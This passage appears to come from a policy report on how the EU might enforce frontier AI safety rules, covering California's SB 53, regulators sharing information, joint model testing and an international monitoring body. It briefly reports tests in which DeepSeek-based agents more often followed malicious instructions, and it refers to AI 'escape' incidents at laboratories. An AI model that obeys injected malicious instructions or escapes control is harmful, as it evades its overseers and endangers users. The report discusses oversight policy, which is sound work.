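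Home-state rules could therefore replace part of the EU's work on catastrophic risk, but little of the rest. They are more useful as a source of evidence. If a laboratory publishes one account of its safety tests in California and gives the AI Office another, investigators can ask which is true, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the California law too. Private groups can also compare a company's promises with its behaviour. In February 2026, the watchdog The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

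The EU would take a risk by relying on state laws such as California's, because the federal government might remove them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation, and Congress could also override them.

### Sharing information and testing together

Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Such an arrangement could let the AI Office compare the incident reports that a laboratory sends to the EU and California. The EU does not seem to have announced one with either American state. SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign regulators.

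Competition authorities often ask a company to waive confidentiality so that they can discuss its case with colleagues abroad, and the AI Office could do the same. A laboratory has good reason to agree if it wants a merger approved, but less if it is under investigation. Authorities can also share methods without naming a company. California's privacy agency signed a cooperation declaration with its French counterpart in 2024, so state officials can work with European regulators without waiting for the federal government.

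Government AI safety institutes cooperate on testing models through an international network, which ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, founded in November 2024. The network has since run joint tests to compare methods. This cooperation can help the AI Office design a better evaluation, but the institutes are mostly technical bodies that cannot fine anyone or force a laboratory to open its servers. The American member also has a conflicting task, because in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

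The center may be more willing to help with Chinese models. In September 2025, it published tests in which agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The center had an interest in making American products look better, so the AI Office would have to repeat the tests. It could do so without permission from either government because the weights of DeepSeek's models are public.

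### Proposals for an international monitoring body

In 2026, Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed it and the EU backed it, according to Uuk. The think tanks behind November's open letter asked EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. Virkkunen has raised the subject in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, arguing that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to happen again.

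Washington opposes international regulation, arguing that it would slow innovation, and Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". The EU renewed its efforts after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with Congress but expected them to take time. The new Congress could fund testing or require American laboratories to report incidents, but any such law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

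Even a body with American support would probably start by collecting incident reports and comparing test results. That could settle some factual questions, such as whether several laboratories have had the same kind of escape, before an authority opens a case. Without American support, the body could still study released models, but it would have no more access to unreleased ones in San Francisco than the AI Office has now.
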